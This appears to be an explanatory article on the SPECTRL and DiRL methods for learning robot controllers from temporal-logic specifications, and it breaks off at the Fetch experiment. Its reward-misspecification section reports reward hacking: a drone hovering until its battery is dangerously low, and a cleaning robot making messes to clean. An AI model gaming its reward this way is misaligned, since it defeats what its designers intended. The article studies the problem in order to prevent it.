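# Specification-guided reinforcement learning at Penn: SPECTRL and DiRL

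## What problem does specification-guided reinforcement learning address?

Specification-guided reinforcement learning trains a robot or other automatic controller from a logical formula that describes its task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer describes the task with numerical rewards, and the controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. These rewards are hard to write well when a task has several steps or safety rules. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania therefore developed two methods that start from a formula. SPECTRL (2019) is a language with a compiler that turns formulas into rewards, and DiRL (2021) is an algorithm that splits the same formulas into subtasks and plans over them.

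### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, such as the possible positions of a warehouse robot and its load, and a set of actions, such as the velocities the robot can choose. It also has a distribution over starting states and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in that run. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it must learn from trajectories it gathers by resetting a simulator or the physical robot and then taking one action at a time.

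The designer supplies a reward function r(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If runs have no fixed end, that total can be infinite, so most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

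*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial by the group behind SPECTRL and DiRL, gives an example in which an agent earns 1 for every step it spends in a goal state. Under one policy, the agent reaches the goal after one step in half of its runs and stays there; in the other half it falls into a dead end. With discount factor γ, a successful run earns γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9. The policy's expected value is half of that, 4.5. This number is enough to compare the policy with others, but nobody could tell from it alone that the agent fails half the time.

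### Two jobs in one number

The tutorial's main example is a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse without hitting anything. Its designer must decide when the robot receives reward, how large the collision penalty should be relative to the delivery reward, and how much feedback to give along the way. These choices are easy to get wrong. Suppose the robot loses one point per step, the safe route around a shelf is thirty steps longer than the route that clips it, and the collision penalty is twenty points. The robot then scores ten points higher by clipping the shelf than by going around it.

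This is reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward an agent trains on and what its designer wants. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), defines a training reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. In the warehouse, the reward function ranks the collision above the detour that the designer prefers.

An agent that optimizes such a reward can score well without achieving the intended goal, which is called reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) borrows an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which an office-cleaning robot rewarded only for cleaning up a mess may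 learn to make a mess first.

A cautious designer might use a simple reward that is 1 when the robot reaches region B and 0 otherwise. This leaves little to exploit, but the robot has nothing to learn from until it reaches B by chance, which takes longer as the task gets longer. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds partial credit so that the agent can learn before it first completes the task. The tutorial's example is a reward equal to minus the distance to B, which increases with every step toward B.

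Partial credit creates its own design problems. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020), the paper that introduced SPECTRL, lists several. A designer who rewards subgoals by hand must decide how much a subgoal should count against a violated constraint, what to do if there are several ways to reach it, and how to stop the agent from collecting the same subgoal reward repeatedly, as the cleaning robot does.

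The 2025 tutorial attributes the problem to conflating task specification, which means deciding what the agent should accomplish, with reward shaping, which means choosing rewards that help it learn. A hand-written reward function has to do both, so a designer who adjusts it to speed up learning may change the task without noticing. Li and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, an older technique that avoids this conflict by adding training rewards without changing the optimal policy. But it preserves only the task that the original reward encodes, so someone still has to write that reward correctly.

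### A task that needs memory

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of the form r(s, a). The tutorial's example is going to a place and coming back.

A robot that moves reliably must travel from home to a target and back along a corridor of three cells, with home at the left end and the target at the right. In the middle cell, it should move right on the way out and left on the way back. The correct action depends on whether the robot has already visited the target, which its current position doesn't show. A reward function of the form r(s, a) assigns the same reward to "move right from the middle cell" on both legs of the trip.

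Changing the numbers does not help. For any discounted reward of this form in a small MDP like the corridor, a standard result guarantees that at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. Such a policy can cross the middle cell in only one direction, so it never completes the round trip, even though it earns the highest possible score.

The designer can fix this by adding a bit to the robot's state that records whether it has visited the target. The reward can then depend on arriving home with the bit set, and the policy can choose a different action in the middle cell on each leg. Designers have long added such bits by hand. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider this one of the main burdens of writing rewards, because a task with many subtasks needs a bit for each, and the bits have to interact correctly with the rewards.

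### Saying what the task is

The task can also be written in temporal logic, a language of formulas about sequences of events that computer scientists have used since the 1970s to state what a program must do over time. Its two operators that matter most here are "eventually" and "always". Each applies to a predicate p, which is a true-or-false test on a single state, such as "inside region B". "Eventually p" is true of a trajectory if p holds in at least one of its states, and "always p" is true if p holds in every one.

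Penn's ASSET Center (the letters stand for AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness) uses a kitchen task as its illustration. In a short research summary, the ASSET Center's *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, the task of cooking pasta becomes:

Always (not spill) and Eventually (cooked pasta)

A robot that stands still satisfies the first half of the formula, which forbids spills, but fails the second, which requires cooking the pasta. A robot that cooks the pasta but spills some water on the way also fails, no matter how good the pasta is. Nobody has to choose a penalty for spills, because the formula doesn't let the robot make up for a spill by cooking well.

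A specification is a formula of this kind, which is true or false of a whole trajectory. Learning from a specification means looking for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, which is the chance that the policy's trajectory makes the formula true. The policy worth 4.5 in the earlier example satisfies "Eventually goal" with probability 0.5, which is easy to interpret. Tasks that depend on history are also easy to state. For example, the round trip is "Eventually target; Eventually home", where the semicolon means "and then".

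Even with a logical specification, someone must supply the predicates, and a test for "cooked pasta" is much harder to build than a test for position. The learner also still needs guidance, because a true-or-false result at the end of a run is as sparse as a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. But once the designer has specified the task, an algorithm can take over the reward shaping.

### Earlier approaches

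Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct, already had algorithms for building controllers from temporal logic. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that these typically searched exhaustively through control policies, which is infeasible for most robot tasks with continuous states and actions. By 2019, two other lines of work had brought logic or automata into reinforcement learning.

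Li and colleagues, at Boston University and MIT, proposed truncated linear temporal logic (TLTL), a version of temporal logic for runs of finite length. Their method turns a formula directly into a reward called the robustness degree. This number is positive when the formula is true and negative when it is false, and its size shows by how much the formula is satisfied or violated. A test such as "s is less than 10" becomes 10 − s. "And" becomes the minimum of two values and "or" the maximum; "always" becomes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. In their example, the formula is "eventually s is less than 10" and s is 11, then 5. The two steps score −1 and 5, so the trajectory's robustness is the maximum, 5.

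They tried this on a simulated three-jointed arm that had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. For comparison, they wrote two rewards by hand. One gave 5 points near the goal and −2 inside an obstacle. The other penalized distance from the goal and rewarded distance from the obstacles, so the arm received more reward for moving further from an obstacle it had already cleared, which the task did not require. The arm learned faster with the TLTL reward and ended with better policies. However, they measured performance by the robustness degree, which the TLTL reward optimizes and the others do not, so the comparison somewhat favors TLTL.

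TLTL's reward depends on the whole trajectory, but the method does not add a record of finished subtasks, like the extra bit in the corridor, to the state the policy uses to choose actions. Li and colleagues also ran a task with goals in sequence, using policies whose parameters change at each time step. In that case, the time step can replace the record as long as every run finishes the subtasks at roughly the same times. Jothimurugan and colleagues regard the missing record as the main difference between TLTL and their own approach.

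Reward machines give the policy a memory of earlier events. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), the user writes a small automaton that changes state as events occur and outputs the reward at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account, with the example of an office robot that must deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations. The machine begins in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot picks up a cup. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and stops. If the robot breaks a decoration at any point, the machine stops with no reward. The policy takes both the robot's position and the machine's state as input, so it can act differently before and after the pickup.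 The same machine encodes the round trip if the target replaces the coffee, home replaces the office, and the decorations are left out.

The learning algorithm can also exploit the structure of the machine, for instance by training a separate policy for each state. And because users choose the rewards themselves, they can grade outcomes more finely than true or false. Toro Icarte and colleagues present this as an advantage over methods that start from logic. But it means users have to write numerical rewards again. Formulas can be translated into machines automatically, but Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), who introduced DiRL in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, observe that the resulting machines give sparse rewards.

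In 2019, a designer could generate dense rewards from a formula, but without any memory of the agent's progress through the task. Adding that memory meant writing an automaton and assigning its rewards by hand. SPECTRL's compiler was an attempt to generate both the dense rewards and the memory from one formula.

### The Penn group

Kishor Jothimurugan, then a doctoral student at Penn, presented SPECTRL with Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019; the online version dates from 2020. Alur, his adviser, had worked on formal methods for decades and is known for timed automata. Bastani's research combines programming languages and machine learning. Suguman Bansal joined them as a postdoctoral fellow, and the four presented DiRL at NeurIPS in 2021. Bansal was to move to the Georgia Institute of Technology in January 2023, according to the biographies in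 *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for an earlier tutorial.

Both papers predate the ASSET Center, which by its own account opened in the summer of 2022 under Alur's direction. The center now lists specification-guided reinforcement learning among its research, with Alur, Bastani and the roboticist Dinesh Jayaraman as the faculty.

*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan's 2023 doctoral dissertation, brought together the two methods and results on the limits of translating formulas into rewards. It also extended the approach to several agents with separate goals and to the formal verification of neural network controllers.

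The 2025 tutorial acknowledges award 2331783 from the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF ran the program with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and its first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Alur leads one of them, SpecsRL, with Bastani, Jayaraman and Eric Wong. According to Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the team began work in October 2023 and planned to test its methods on a robot doing tasks such as cooking pasta in a mock kitchen. The team also planned to use visual examples to show the robot what phrases such as "boil water" mean, which would supply the predicates that SPECTRL and DiRL take as given.

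## How does SPECTRL turn a written task into a reward?

A SPECTRL user writes a formula and supplies a numerical score for each predicate in it. The compiler uses these to build an automaton that tracks progress through the task, then builds a reward from the automaton. Jothimurugan and colleagues explain the steps with an example in which a robot must reach a target q and then a target p, while avoiding an obstacle O and keeping its fuel above zero. The robot could be a quadcopter that flies to q, takes a photograph and returns to its owner at p without hitting a building.

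### The language

SPECTRL has four constructs. In the list below, φ, φ1 and φ2 are specifications, and b is a predicate or several joined by "and" and "or".

- "achieve b" is true of a trajectory if b holds in at least one of its states.
- "φ ensuring b" is true if φ is true and b holds in every state.
- "φ1; φ2" is true if the trajectory splits into a first part that satisfies φ1 and a second part that satisfies φ2.
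- "φ1 or φ2" is true if at least one of the two is true.

The example becomes:

achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

"Reach q" means coming within distance 1 of q, where distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so the target region Q is a square around q. P is the same kind of square around p. The semicolon inside the brackets is shorthand for "achieve reach q; achieve reach p". The "ensuring" condition applies throughout the flight. A quadcopter that passes p first can still succeed if it later visits q and then p again.

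The language is a fragment of temporal logic for runs of finite length, so it cannot express a task such as patrolling forever. It has no operator for "not", but a user can write any test on a single state as a predicate, including "outside O". Jothimurugan and colleagues restricted the language because doing so makes automatic reward shaping possible.

### From true or false to a number

The simplest reward for a formula is 1 at the end of a run that satisfies it and 0 otherwise. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the 2025 tutorial proves that maximizing the expected reward maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula, because the two are equal. But the reward is sparse, since the agent receives it only at the end of a successful run.

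SPECTRL therefore starts from quantitative semantics, which score a formula by its margin, as TLTL's robustness degree does. The user supplies the value of each predicate. "Reach q" has the value 1 − d(s, q), where d is distance and s is the current state. "Avoid O" has the value d(s, O), which is 0 inside the obstacle. The fuel predicate can use the fuel level.

The compiler combines these values with the same minimum and maximum rules as TLTL, treating "achieve b" as "eventually b" and "φ ensuring b" as "φ and always b". For "φ1; φ2", each way of splitting the trajectory in two is scored by the lower of φ1's value on the first part and φ2's value on the second, and the highest score is kept.

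Suppose the quadcopter passes within 0.2 of q and then within 0.4 of p, never comes closer than 0.5 to O, and finishes with 1.5 units of fuel. The four values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.5. The formula's value is the smallest of these, 0.5, which is the clearance from the obstacle. A closer pass over q would not raise it.

TLTL would use this number directly as the reward. However, the best split is known only after the flight. If the quadcopter crosses Q three times, the formula's value is based on the most favorable crossing, but the policy has to steer toward either q or p during the flight, before that crossing can be identified.

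### The task monitor

The task monitor supplies this memory. It is an automaton with a finite number of states, which record completed subtasks, and registers, which hold real numbers. The monitor for the example has four states and four registers.

The monitor starts in state 1, meaning the quadcopter has not yet reached q. The monitor can move to state 2 when the quadcopter is inside Q, and register x1 then records 1 − d(s, q). Register x3 holds the smallest distance to O so far, and x4 holds the lowest fuel level so far. The monitor can move from state 2 to state 3 only if x1, x3 and x4 are all positive. It can move from state 3 to the final state 4 when the quadcopter is inside P, and x2 then records 1 − d(s, p). The reward for a completed run is the minimum of the four registers.

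State 3 exists to check the constraints before the second leg. If the quadcopter hits O on the way to q, x3 drops to 0 and can never rise again, so the monitor cannot get past state 2. A direct transition from state 2 to state 4 makes the same check, so the extra state need not add a time step.

Jothimurugan and colleagues compare building the monitor to compiling a regular expression into an automaton. "Achieve b" produces two states and a register for b's value on completion. "Ensuring b" adds a register for the lowest value of b so far. A sequence links the end of one monitor to the start of the next, provided the first part has scored above zero. "Or" merges two starting states into one. The result has no cycles except loops from a state to itself, so a robot cannot collect credit repeatedly for the same subtask the way the cleaning robot did.

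The compiler then adds the monitor to the MDP, so each state consists of the robot's physical state, the monitor state and the register values. Each action consists of a physical action, such as a velocity, and a choice among the monitor transitions whose conditions currently hold.

The policy makes this choice because the best moment to count a subtask as finished depends on the rest of the run. If the policy counts it as finished at the edge of Q, x1 might be only 0.05, which would cap the final reward at 0.05. Waiting two steps might raise x1 to 0.9, but it uses time and fuel that the quadcopter may need to reach p. The compiler has no model of how the robot moves, so it cannot settle this trade-off in advance. The same mechanism lets the policy choose which subtask to pursue when subtasks are joined by "or".

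The policy has one small neural network per monitor state, so the network for state 1 can learn to fly to q and the network for state 3 can learn to fly to p, even when the quadcopter is in the same place. Each network receives the physical state and the registers, and outputs a physical action and a score for each outgoing transition. According to Jothimurugan's dissertation, the policy takes the highest-scoring transition among those available. After training, the monitor stays in the controller as its memory.

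By Theorem 3.1 in the SPECTRL paper, a trajectory satisfies the specification if and only if some sequence of monitor transitions gives it a positive reward in the enlarged MDP. A positive reward therefore always means success, but a policy can fly the right route and still score badly if it chooses the wrong monitor transitions, for example by never moving the monitor out of state 1.

### Partial credit for unfinished runs

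So far, a run that ends before the final monitor state scores −∞, which is no help to a learner that has never finished the task. The compiler replaces this value with a shaped reward:

max α(s_j, q_T, v_j) + 2C_u(d − D) + C_ℓ

Here q_T is the monitor state at the end of the run (not the target q), and s_j and v_j are the physical state and registers at step j. The function α measures how close the monitor is to leaving its current state, using the highest quantitative value among the transitions out. In state 1 of the example, α is 1 − d(s, q). The maximum is over the steps since the monitor entered q_T, so the reward reflects the robot's closest approach even if it drifts away afterwards.

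The other terms depend on progress through the monitor. Here d (without arguments) is the length of the longest path from the monitor's first state to q_T, and D is the largest such length for any state. C_u is an upper bound on the size of α, and C_ℓ is below the reward of every completed run. Completed runs keep their original reward.

Suppose α always lies between −10 and 10 and every completed run scores above −5, so C_u = 10 and C_ℓ = −5. In the example, D is 3. One quadcopter never gets closer than 2 to q. Its best α is −1 and its d is 0, so it scores −1 + 20(0 − 3) − 5 = −66. Another reaches q, passes the check at state 3, and then never gets closer than 6 to p. Its best α is −5 and its d is 2, so it scores −5 + 20(2 − 3) − 5 = −30. The second run scores higher, although the quadcopter stayed further from its current target.

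With these constants, the possible scores are:

| Monitor state at the end | Progress | d | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q not reached | 0 | −75 to −55 |
| 2 | q reached, constraints not yet passed | 1 | −55 to −35 |
| 3 | on the way to p | 2 | −35 to −15 |
| 4 | p reached | 3 | above −5 |

The ranges for unfinished runs can touch but not overlap, because each step of progress adds 2C_u, the most α can vary.

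The ordering can also favor an unsafe failure over a safe one. If the quadcopter passes the check at state 3, flies through O and then reaches p, x3 is 0 and the run scores 0. This run violates the specification but scores 30 points more than the one that stayed clear of O and stopped short of p. A successful run still scores higher than both, but a policy that cannot yet fly around O gets a higher reward by flying through it than by stopping.

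### What the shaping preserves

Theorem 3.2 guarantees that if one run has a higher reward than another before shaping, it also has a higher reward afterwards. It also guarantees that if two unfinished runs end at different depths in the monitor, the deeper one's shaped reward is at least as high as the other's.

Both parts compare single runs. In a deterministic MDP with a fixed starting state, each deterministic policy produces exactly one run, so ranking runs correctly also ranks policies correctly. In a stochastic MDP, a learner compares averages over many runs, and shaping can change the order of those averages even if it preserves the order of the runs. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore guarantee only for deterministic MDPs that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

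An invented example, not taken from the paper, shows the difference. Policy A always succeeds with a margin of 0.1, so its average reward is 0.1. Policy B succeeds 90% of the time with a margin of 0.9 and scores −2 when it fails, so its average reward is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.61. Maximizing average reward therefore selects B, although A always satisfies the specification.

If B's failures are unfinished runs, the shaping itself reverses the ranking, because those runs would have scored −∞ before shaping and A would have won. The result also depends on C_ℓ, which the theorem requires only to be low enough. Lowering C_ℓ lowers the score of a failure, and A overtakes B once that score drops below −7.1. Whoever sets C_ℓ is therefore deciding how much margin to trade for reliability, which is close to choosing the collision penalty that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary. The plain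 1-or-0 reward ranks the two policies correctly, with A at 1 and B at 0.9, but is hard to learn from.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about their own reward, which also uses margins. When transitions are deterministic and the action set is finite, they prove that a policy with the highest expected return satisfies the specification with probability 1, provided that a run with a positive score exists from almost every starting state. In stochastic settings, they prove only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. The bound is the average score divided by the highest possible score, where failures score zero or less. If the highest possible score in the invented example is 0.9, the bound is 68% for B and 11% for A, even though A never fails.

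### The 2019 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested SPECTRL mainly on a simulated robot moving in a plane. The robot starts at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel, chooses a velocity at each of 40 steps, and moves with some random noise. The obstacle is a square from (4, 4) to (6, 6), directly between the start and the first goal at (5, 10). All seven tasks require avoiding it:

1. Reach (5, 10).
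2. Reach (5, 10) without running out of fuel.
3. Reach (5, 10), then return to (5, 0).
4. Reach either (5, 10) or (10, 0), then (10, 10).
5. Do task 3, then reach (10, 0).
6. Do task 5, then reach (10, 10).
7. Do task 6, then reach (0, 0).

SPECTRL trained its policies with augmented random search, which makes random changes to a policy's parameters and moves toward the changes that score better. The method needs only one score per run, so it suits a reward defined on whole trajectories. The baselines were TLTL with the same search algorithm, the constrained cross-entropy method (an algorithm for tasks with constraints), and SPECTRL without the shaping for unfinished runs.

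SPECTRL's success rate came close to 100% in all five training runs on each of the first five tasks, and in four of five runs on each of the two longest. The published curves average three runs per task, leaving out the best and worst, so they would not show the failed run on either long task. The optimality guarantee does not cover these experiments because the robot's motion is noisy, but the high success rates suggest that margins and reliability rarely conflicted here.

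TLTL did about as well on tasks 1, 3 and 4 in at least some runs, though it learned tasks 1 and 4 more slowly. Constrained cross-entropy got worse when task 2 added the fuel constraint. Both did poorly on tasks 5 to 7 because each used a single network that chose actions from the current state alone. In task 5, the robot must leave (5, 0) for (5, 10) at the start and for (10, 0) when it returns, but the network has no record of which visit the robot is on. Task 3 looks similar but does not need memory, since the robot can go up one side of the obstacle and down the other.

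Without reward shaping, SPECTRL still has the monitor's memory, but it can learn only after a random policy happens to reach the final monitor state. Reaching that state becomes less likely with each goal added to the sequence.

The last test was cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart balances a pole. The cart had to move right to position 0.5 and return to 0 while keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. SPECTRL learned the task faster than TLTL, and constrained cross-entropy failed to learn it. TLTL may have learned it without a monitor because the state includes the cart's velocity, which differs between the trip out and the trip back.

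The NeurIPS reviewers questioned whether these tests showed that SPECTRL was necessary. One called the tasks relatively simple and suggested that TLTL might handle them if some history were added to its state. Another asked whether an LSTM, a neural network that learns its own memory, would do as well. The final paper added the cart-pole baselines that reviewers had found missing, but tested neither of these alternatives. On the long tasks, TLTL's dense reward was inadequate without memory, and unshaped SPECTRL's memory was inadequate without the full shaping, but the experiments do not establish that SPECTRL's way of combining the two beats a simpler one.

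A third reviewer worried about physical barriers, because partial credit based on straight-line distance rewards a robot for pressing against a wall when the only way to the goal leads away from it. The reviewer later accepted that the navigation tasks already contained an obstacle. But that obstacle is only two units wide, so the robot can get around it with a small sidestep. This is much easier than navigating a room with its door on the far side.

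In a newer experiment, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner ran a version of SPECTRL with a sparse reward on a simple grid task of visiting a red cell and then a blue one. They report that SPECTRL never succeeded, while their own method always did. This result does not test the shaped reward described here.

Jothimurugan and colleagues also measured how many sample trajectories SPECTRL needed as they added goals to the sequence, and concluded that it scaled well. Their longest task had five goals in an open plane with one obstacle. SPECTRL scaled poorly on the harder benchmarks the group built in 2021, which had rooms and doorways.

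## How does DiRL learn long tasks piece by piece?

DiRL splits a SPECTRL formula into subtasks, trains one policy for each, and searches for the sequence of subtasks that is most likely to succeed. It targets long tasks in which the easiest first step can lead to a dead end.

Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the problem with 9-Rooms, a three-by-three grid of rooms with thick walls and some doors between them. A robot starts in the bottom-left room, S0. It must visit either the top-left room, S1, or the bottom-right room, S2, and then go to the top-right room, S3. It must also avoid O, an obstacle in the room between S0 and S1. With "achieve S1" as shorthand for reaching the region S1, the task is:

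((achieve S1 or achieve S2); achieve S3) ensuring avoid O

The way to S2 is clear and the way to S1 leads past the obstacle, so a learner tends to find S2 first. But walls block the direct route from S2 to S3. The slides for the group's NeurIPS talk include a hand-written reward for this task, which gives −10 inside O and 1 for reaching S3 after S1 or S2, using a counter to record the first visit. The counter changes in the same way for S1 and S2, so the reward doesn't favor S1 until the robot reaches S3. SPECTRL's shaped reward has the same weakness, because reaching either room puts the task monitor at the same depth and earns the same credit for progress. The group calls this problem myopic learning in its 2025 tutorial.

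### From formula to graph

DiRL first compiles the formula into an abstract graph. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another without violating a constraint. The compiler handles SPECTRL's four constructs as follows:

- "Achieve b" produces a start vertex, a final vertex for the region where b holds, and an edge between them.
- "φ1 or φ2" merges the start vertices of the two graphs.
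- "φ1; φ2" removes the start vertex of φ2's graph and connects φ1's final vertices to the vertices that came directly after it.
- "φ ensuring b" keeps the shape of the graph, but each edge now accepts only runs in which b holds at every step. It also removes states that violate b from the target regions.

In 9-Rooms, "achieve S1" and "achieve S2" each add one edge to the graph, and "or" makes both edges start at S0. The semicolon connects both S1 and S2 to S3, and "ensuring" adds "avoid O" to all four edges. The graph therefore has two paths, S0 → S1 → S3 and S0 → S2 → S3.

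Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula if and only if it follows some path from the start vertex to a final vertex and respects the constraint on each edge. The graph also stays small, with at most one more vertex than the formula has operators. The compiler's only input is the formula, so the graph contains no information about walls. DiRL has to learn through training that S2 → S3 is much harder than S1 → S3.

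### Training during the search

A simple approach would be to train a policy for every edge, measure how often each one succeeds, and choose the path whose success rates have the highest product. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can find this path if the product is turned into a sum to minimize. DiRL therefore gives each edge the weight −log P, where P is the edge policy's success probability, because adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. An edge that always succeeds has weight 0, and one that succeeds half the time has weight 0.69.

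With this approach, a policy for S1 → S3 needs to start its training inside S1, but the environment only provides starting states in S0. If the policy trains from the wrong part of S1, it may fail from the places where the robot arrives. Training a policy for every edge also wastes effort on subtasks that the final path doesn't need.

DiRL avoids both problems by training policies during the search. Dijkstra's algorithm works outward from the start, always processing the closest unprocessed vertex. When DiRL processes a vertex, it runs the policies on the shortest known path to that vertex and collects the states in which the robot arrives. It uses these as starting states to train a policy for each outgoing edge, then estimates each policy's success rate from sample runs. The search ends when the closest unprocessed vertex is a final one.

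The table follows the search in 9-Rooms with invented success rates.

| Vertex processed | Edge trained | Success rate of edge | Success rate of path so far | Cost of path so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | S0 → S1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| S0 | S0 → S2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| S2 | S2 → S3 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 3.047 |
| S1 | S1 → S3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.211 |

DiRL processes S2 before S1 because S2 is closer to S0. The policy for S2 → S3 nearly always fails, so the path to S3 through S2 has a length of 3.047. S1 is now the closest unprocessed vertex, at a distance of 0.105. DiRL trains a policy for S1 → S3 and finds a shorter path to S3, with a length of 0.211. It then returns a path policy, which runs the S0 → S1 policy until the robot enters S1 and then switches to the S1 → S3 policy.

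In this case, DiRL had to train all four edges. If the S2 → S3 policy had succeeded 95% of the time, the path through S2 would have had a success rate of about 90%. This is slightly higher than the success rate for reaching S1 alone, so DiRL would have stopped without training S1 → S3.

### What the search guarantees

By Theorem 4.2 in the DiRL paper, a path policy satisfies the specification with probability at least exp(−c), where c is the cost of the path. In the example, this bound is exp(−0.211), or about 0.81.

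To see why, consider only the runs in which each policy safely reaches its target region and the next policy takes over on arrival. The first policy succeeds with probability 0.9. It arrives in the same distribution of states that DiRL used to train and measure the second policy, and in an MDP the future depends only on the current state, so the second policy succeeds in 90% of the runs that get that far. The probability that both succeed is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The actual satisfaction probability can be higher, because a run may also satisfy the formula in another way, such as by straying into S2 and still ending up in S3. DiRL estimates the success rates from samples, so the bound it computes has some sampling error.

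The theorem applies to any path policy, but it does not guarantee that DiRL finds the best one. Dijkstra's algorithm is designed for graphs whose edges have fixed weights. In DiRL, an edge's weight depends on where in the region the robot arrives, which in turn depends on how it got there.

Suppose the task continued from S3 to a fourth region, S4, and the robot could reach S3 with probability 0.81 through S1 or 0.80 through S2. If it comes from S1, it enters S3 by a door far from S4 and then reaches S4 half the time. If it comes from S2, it enters by a door close to S4 and reaches S4 95% of the time. The path through S2 would succeed 76% of the time. But DiRL keeps only the path more likely to reach S3, so it trains the last policy on arrivals from S1 and returns a path that succeeds about 41% of the time.

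Training also rewards an edge policy only for reaching its own target region, not for arriving in a part of that region where the next subtask is easy. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the search order as an effective heuristic, and they acknowledge in their 2025 tutorial that the method does not guarantee an optimal policy.

### How DiRL rewards and scores an edge

DiRL could train each edge policy with a reward of 1 for completing the subtask and 0 otherwise. To speed up learning, the experiments instead used a shaped reward, which adds two terms at every step:

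value of the target predicate + min(0, value of the safety predicate)

For S0 → S1, the first term can be 1 minus the distance to S1, as in SPECTRL's quantitative semantics. The second term is zero while the robot is safe and negative when it violates the constraint. The safety predicate must therefore be negative inside the obstacle O. The distance to O, which SPECTRL used for "avoid O" in 2019, is 0 there, so it would give no penalty.

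If the constraint changes between subtasks, the penalty has to depend on what the robot has already done. Suppose the robot must avoid O until it reaches S1, and then avoid a different obstacle on the way to S3. Under SPECTRL's semantics, a run on the edge S1 → S3 may follow the old constraint for a while before switching to the new one. DiRL therefore records whether the old constraint has held so far. While it has, DiRL penalizes the robot only for violating both constraints at once. Once the old constraint has been broken, DiRL penalizes any violation of the new one.

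The shaped reward is still a hand-designed formula that a policy can exploit. Suppose the safe route around O adds four steps, at an average distance of 3 from S1. Each step earns 1 − 3 = −2, so the detour lowers the total reward by 8 points. If cutting through O puts the robot 0.5 inside the obstacle for two steps, the penalty is only 1 point. The policy with the highest reward then takes the robot through the obstacle.

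To choose a path, DiRL measures how often the policy reaches S1 without touching O, rather than using this reward. A policy that drives through O almost never meets that condition, so the edge S0 → S1 gets a very high weight and the search looks for another path. SPECTRL instead optimizes one shaped reward for the whole task, with no separate measure of success to guide the choice between S1 and S2.

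This check can reveal a bad edge policy, but DiRL trains each edge policy only once and does not adjust the reward if the policy fails. An edge that would be easy with a better reward may therefore look impossible. If every path to the goal uses that edge, DiRL will return a policy that usually fails, though the estimated success rate will show this.

### The 2021 experiments

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with SPECTRL, TLTL, two algorithms for reward machines called QRM and HRM, and the group's earlier method R-AVI, which also plans over regions. They wrote continuous rewards by hand for the reward machines and gave R-AVI the abstract graph that DiRL built. R-AVI cannot handle overlapping regions, so they ran it only on some tasks. They counted an R-AVI run as successful if it reached the final region, even if it broke a constraint on the way, which may overstate R-AVI's performance.

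DiRL produces a policy only when its search ends, so it has no ordinary learning curve. The group instead ran it with different training budgets per edge and plotted the success rate against the total number of steps across all edges. They averaged the results over 10 runs for the room environments and 5 for the robot arm.

In 9-Rooms, most methods did reasonably well at reaching either S1 or S2, and at reaching S1 while avoiding O. Adding S3 to the choice between S1 and S2 made the task much harder. Only DiRL and R-AVI learned it without the obstacle, and only DiRL learned it with the obstacle.

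The group then tested how the methods scale on 16-Rooms, a four-by-four grid. They built tasks from segments. In each segment, the robot must reach a diagonally opposite room by way of one of the two other corners, as in 9-Rooms. Each segment adds four edges to the abstract graph. The five tasks had half a segment, one, two, three and four segments, so the longest had 16 edges and 16 possible paths. With all doors open, DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, while no baseline scaled beyond one segment. DiRL also learned all five when many doors were blocked.

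The number of samples DiRL needed grew roughly linearly with the number of edges. DiRL trains each edge at most once, so linear growth is expected if each subtask takes about the same amount of training. R-AVI trains its edge policies repeatedly from different starting states, and the group says this is why it scales poorly. They attribute SPECTRL's failures to its lack of both decomposition and high-level planning, but the experiments do not measure the two effects separately.

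The third environment was Fetch, a simulated robot arm that picks up a block and moves it. Its state has 25 dimensions, compared with two in the room environments. The basic task was:

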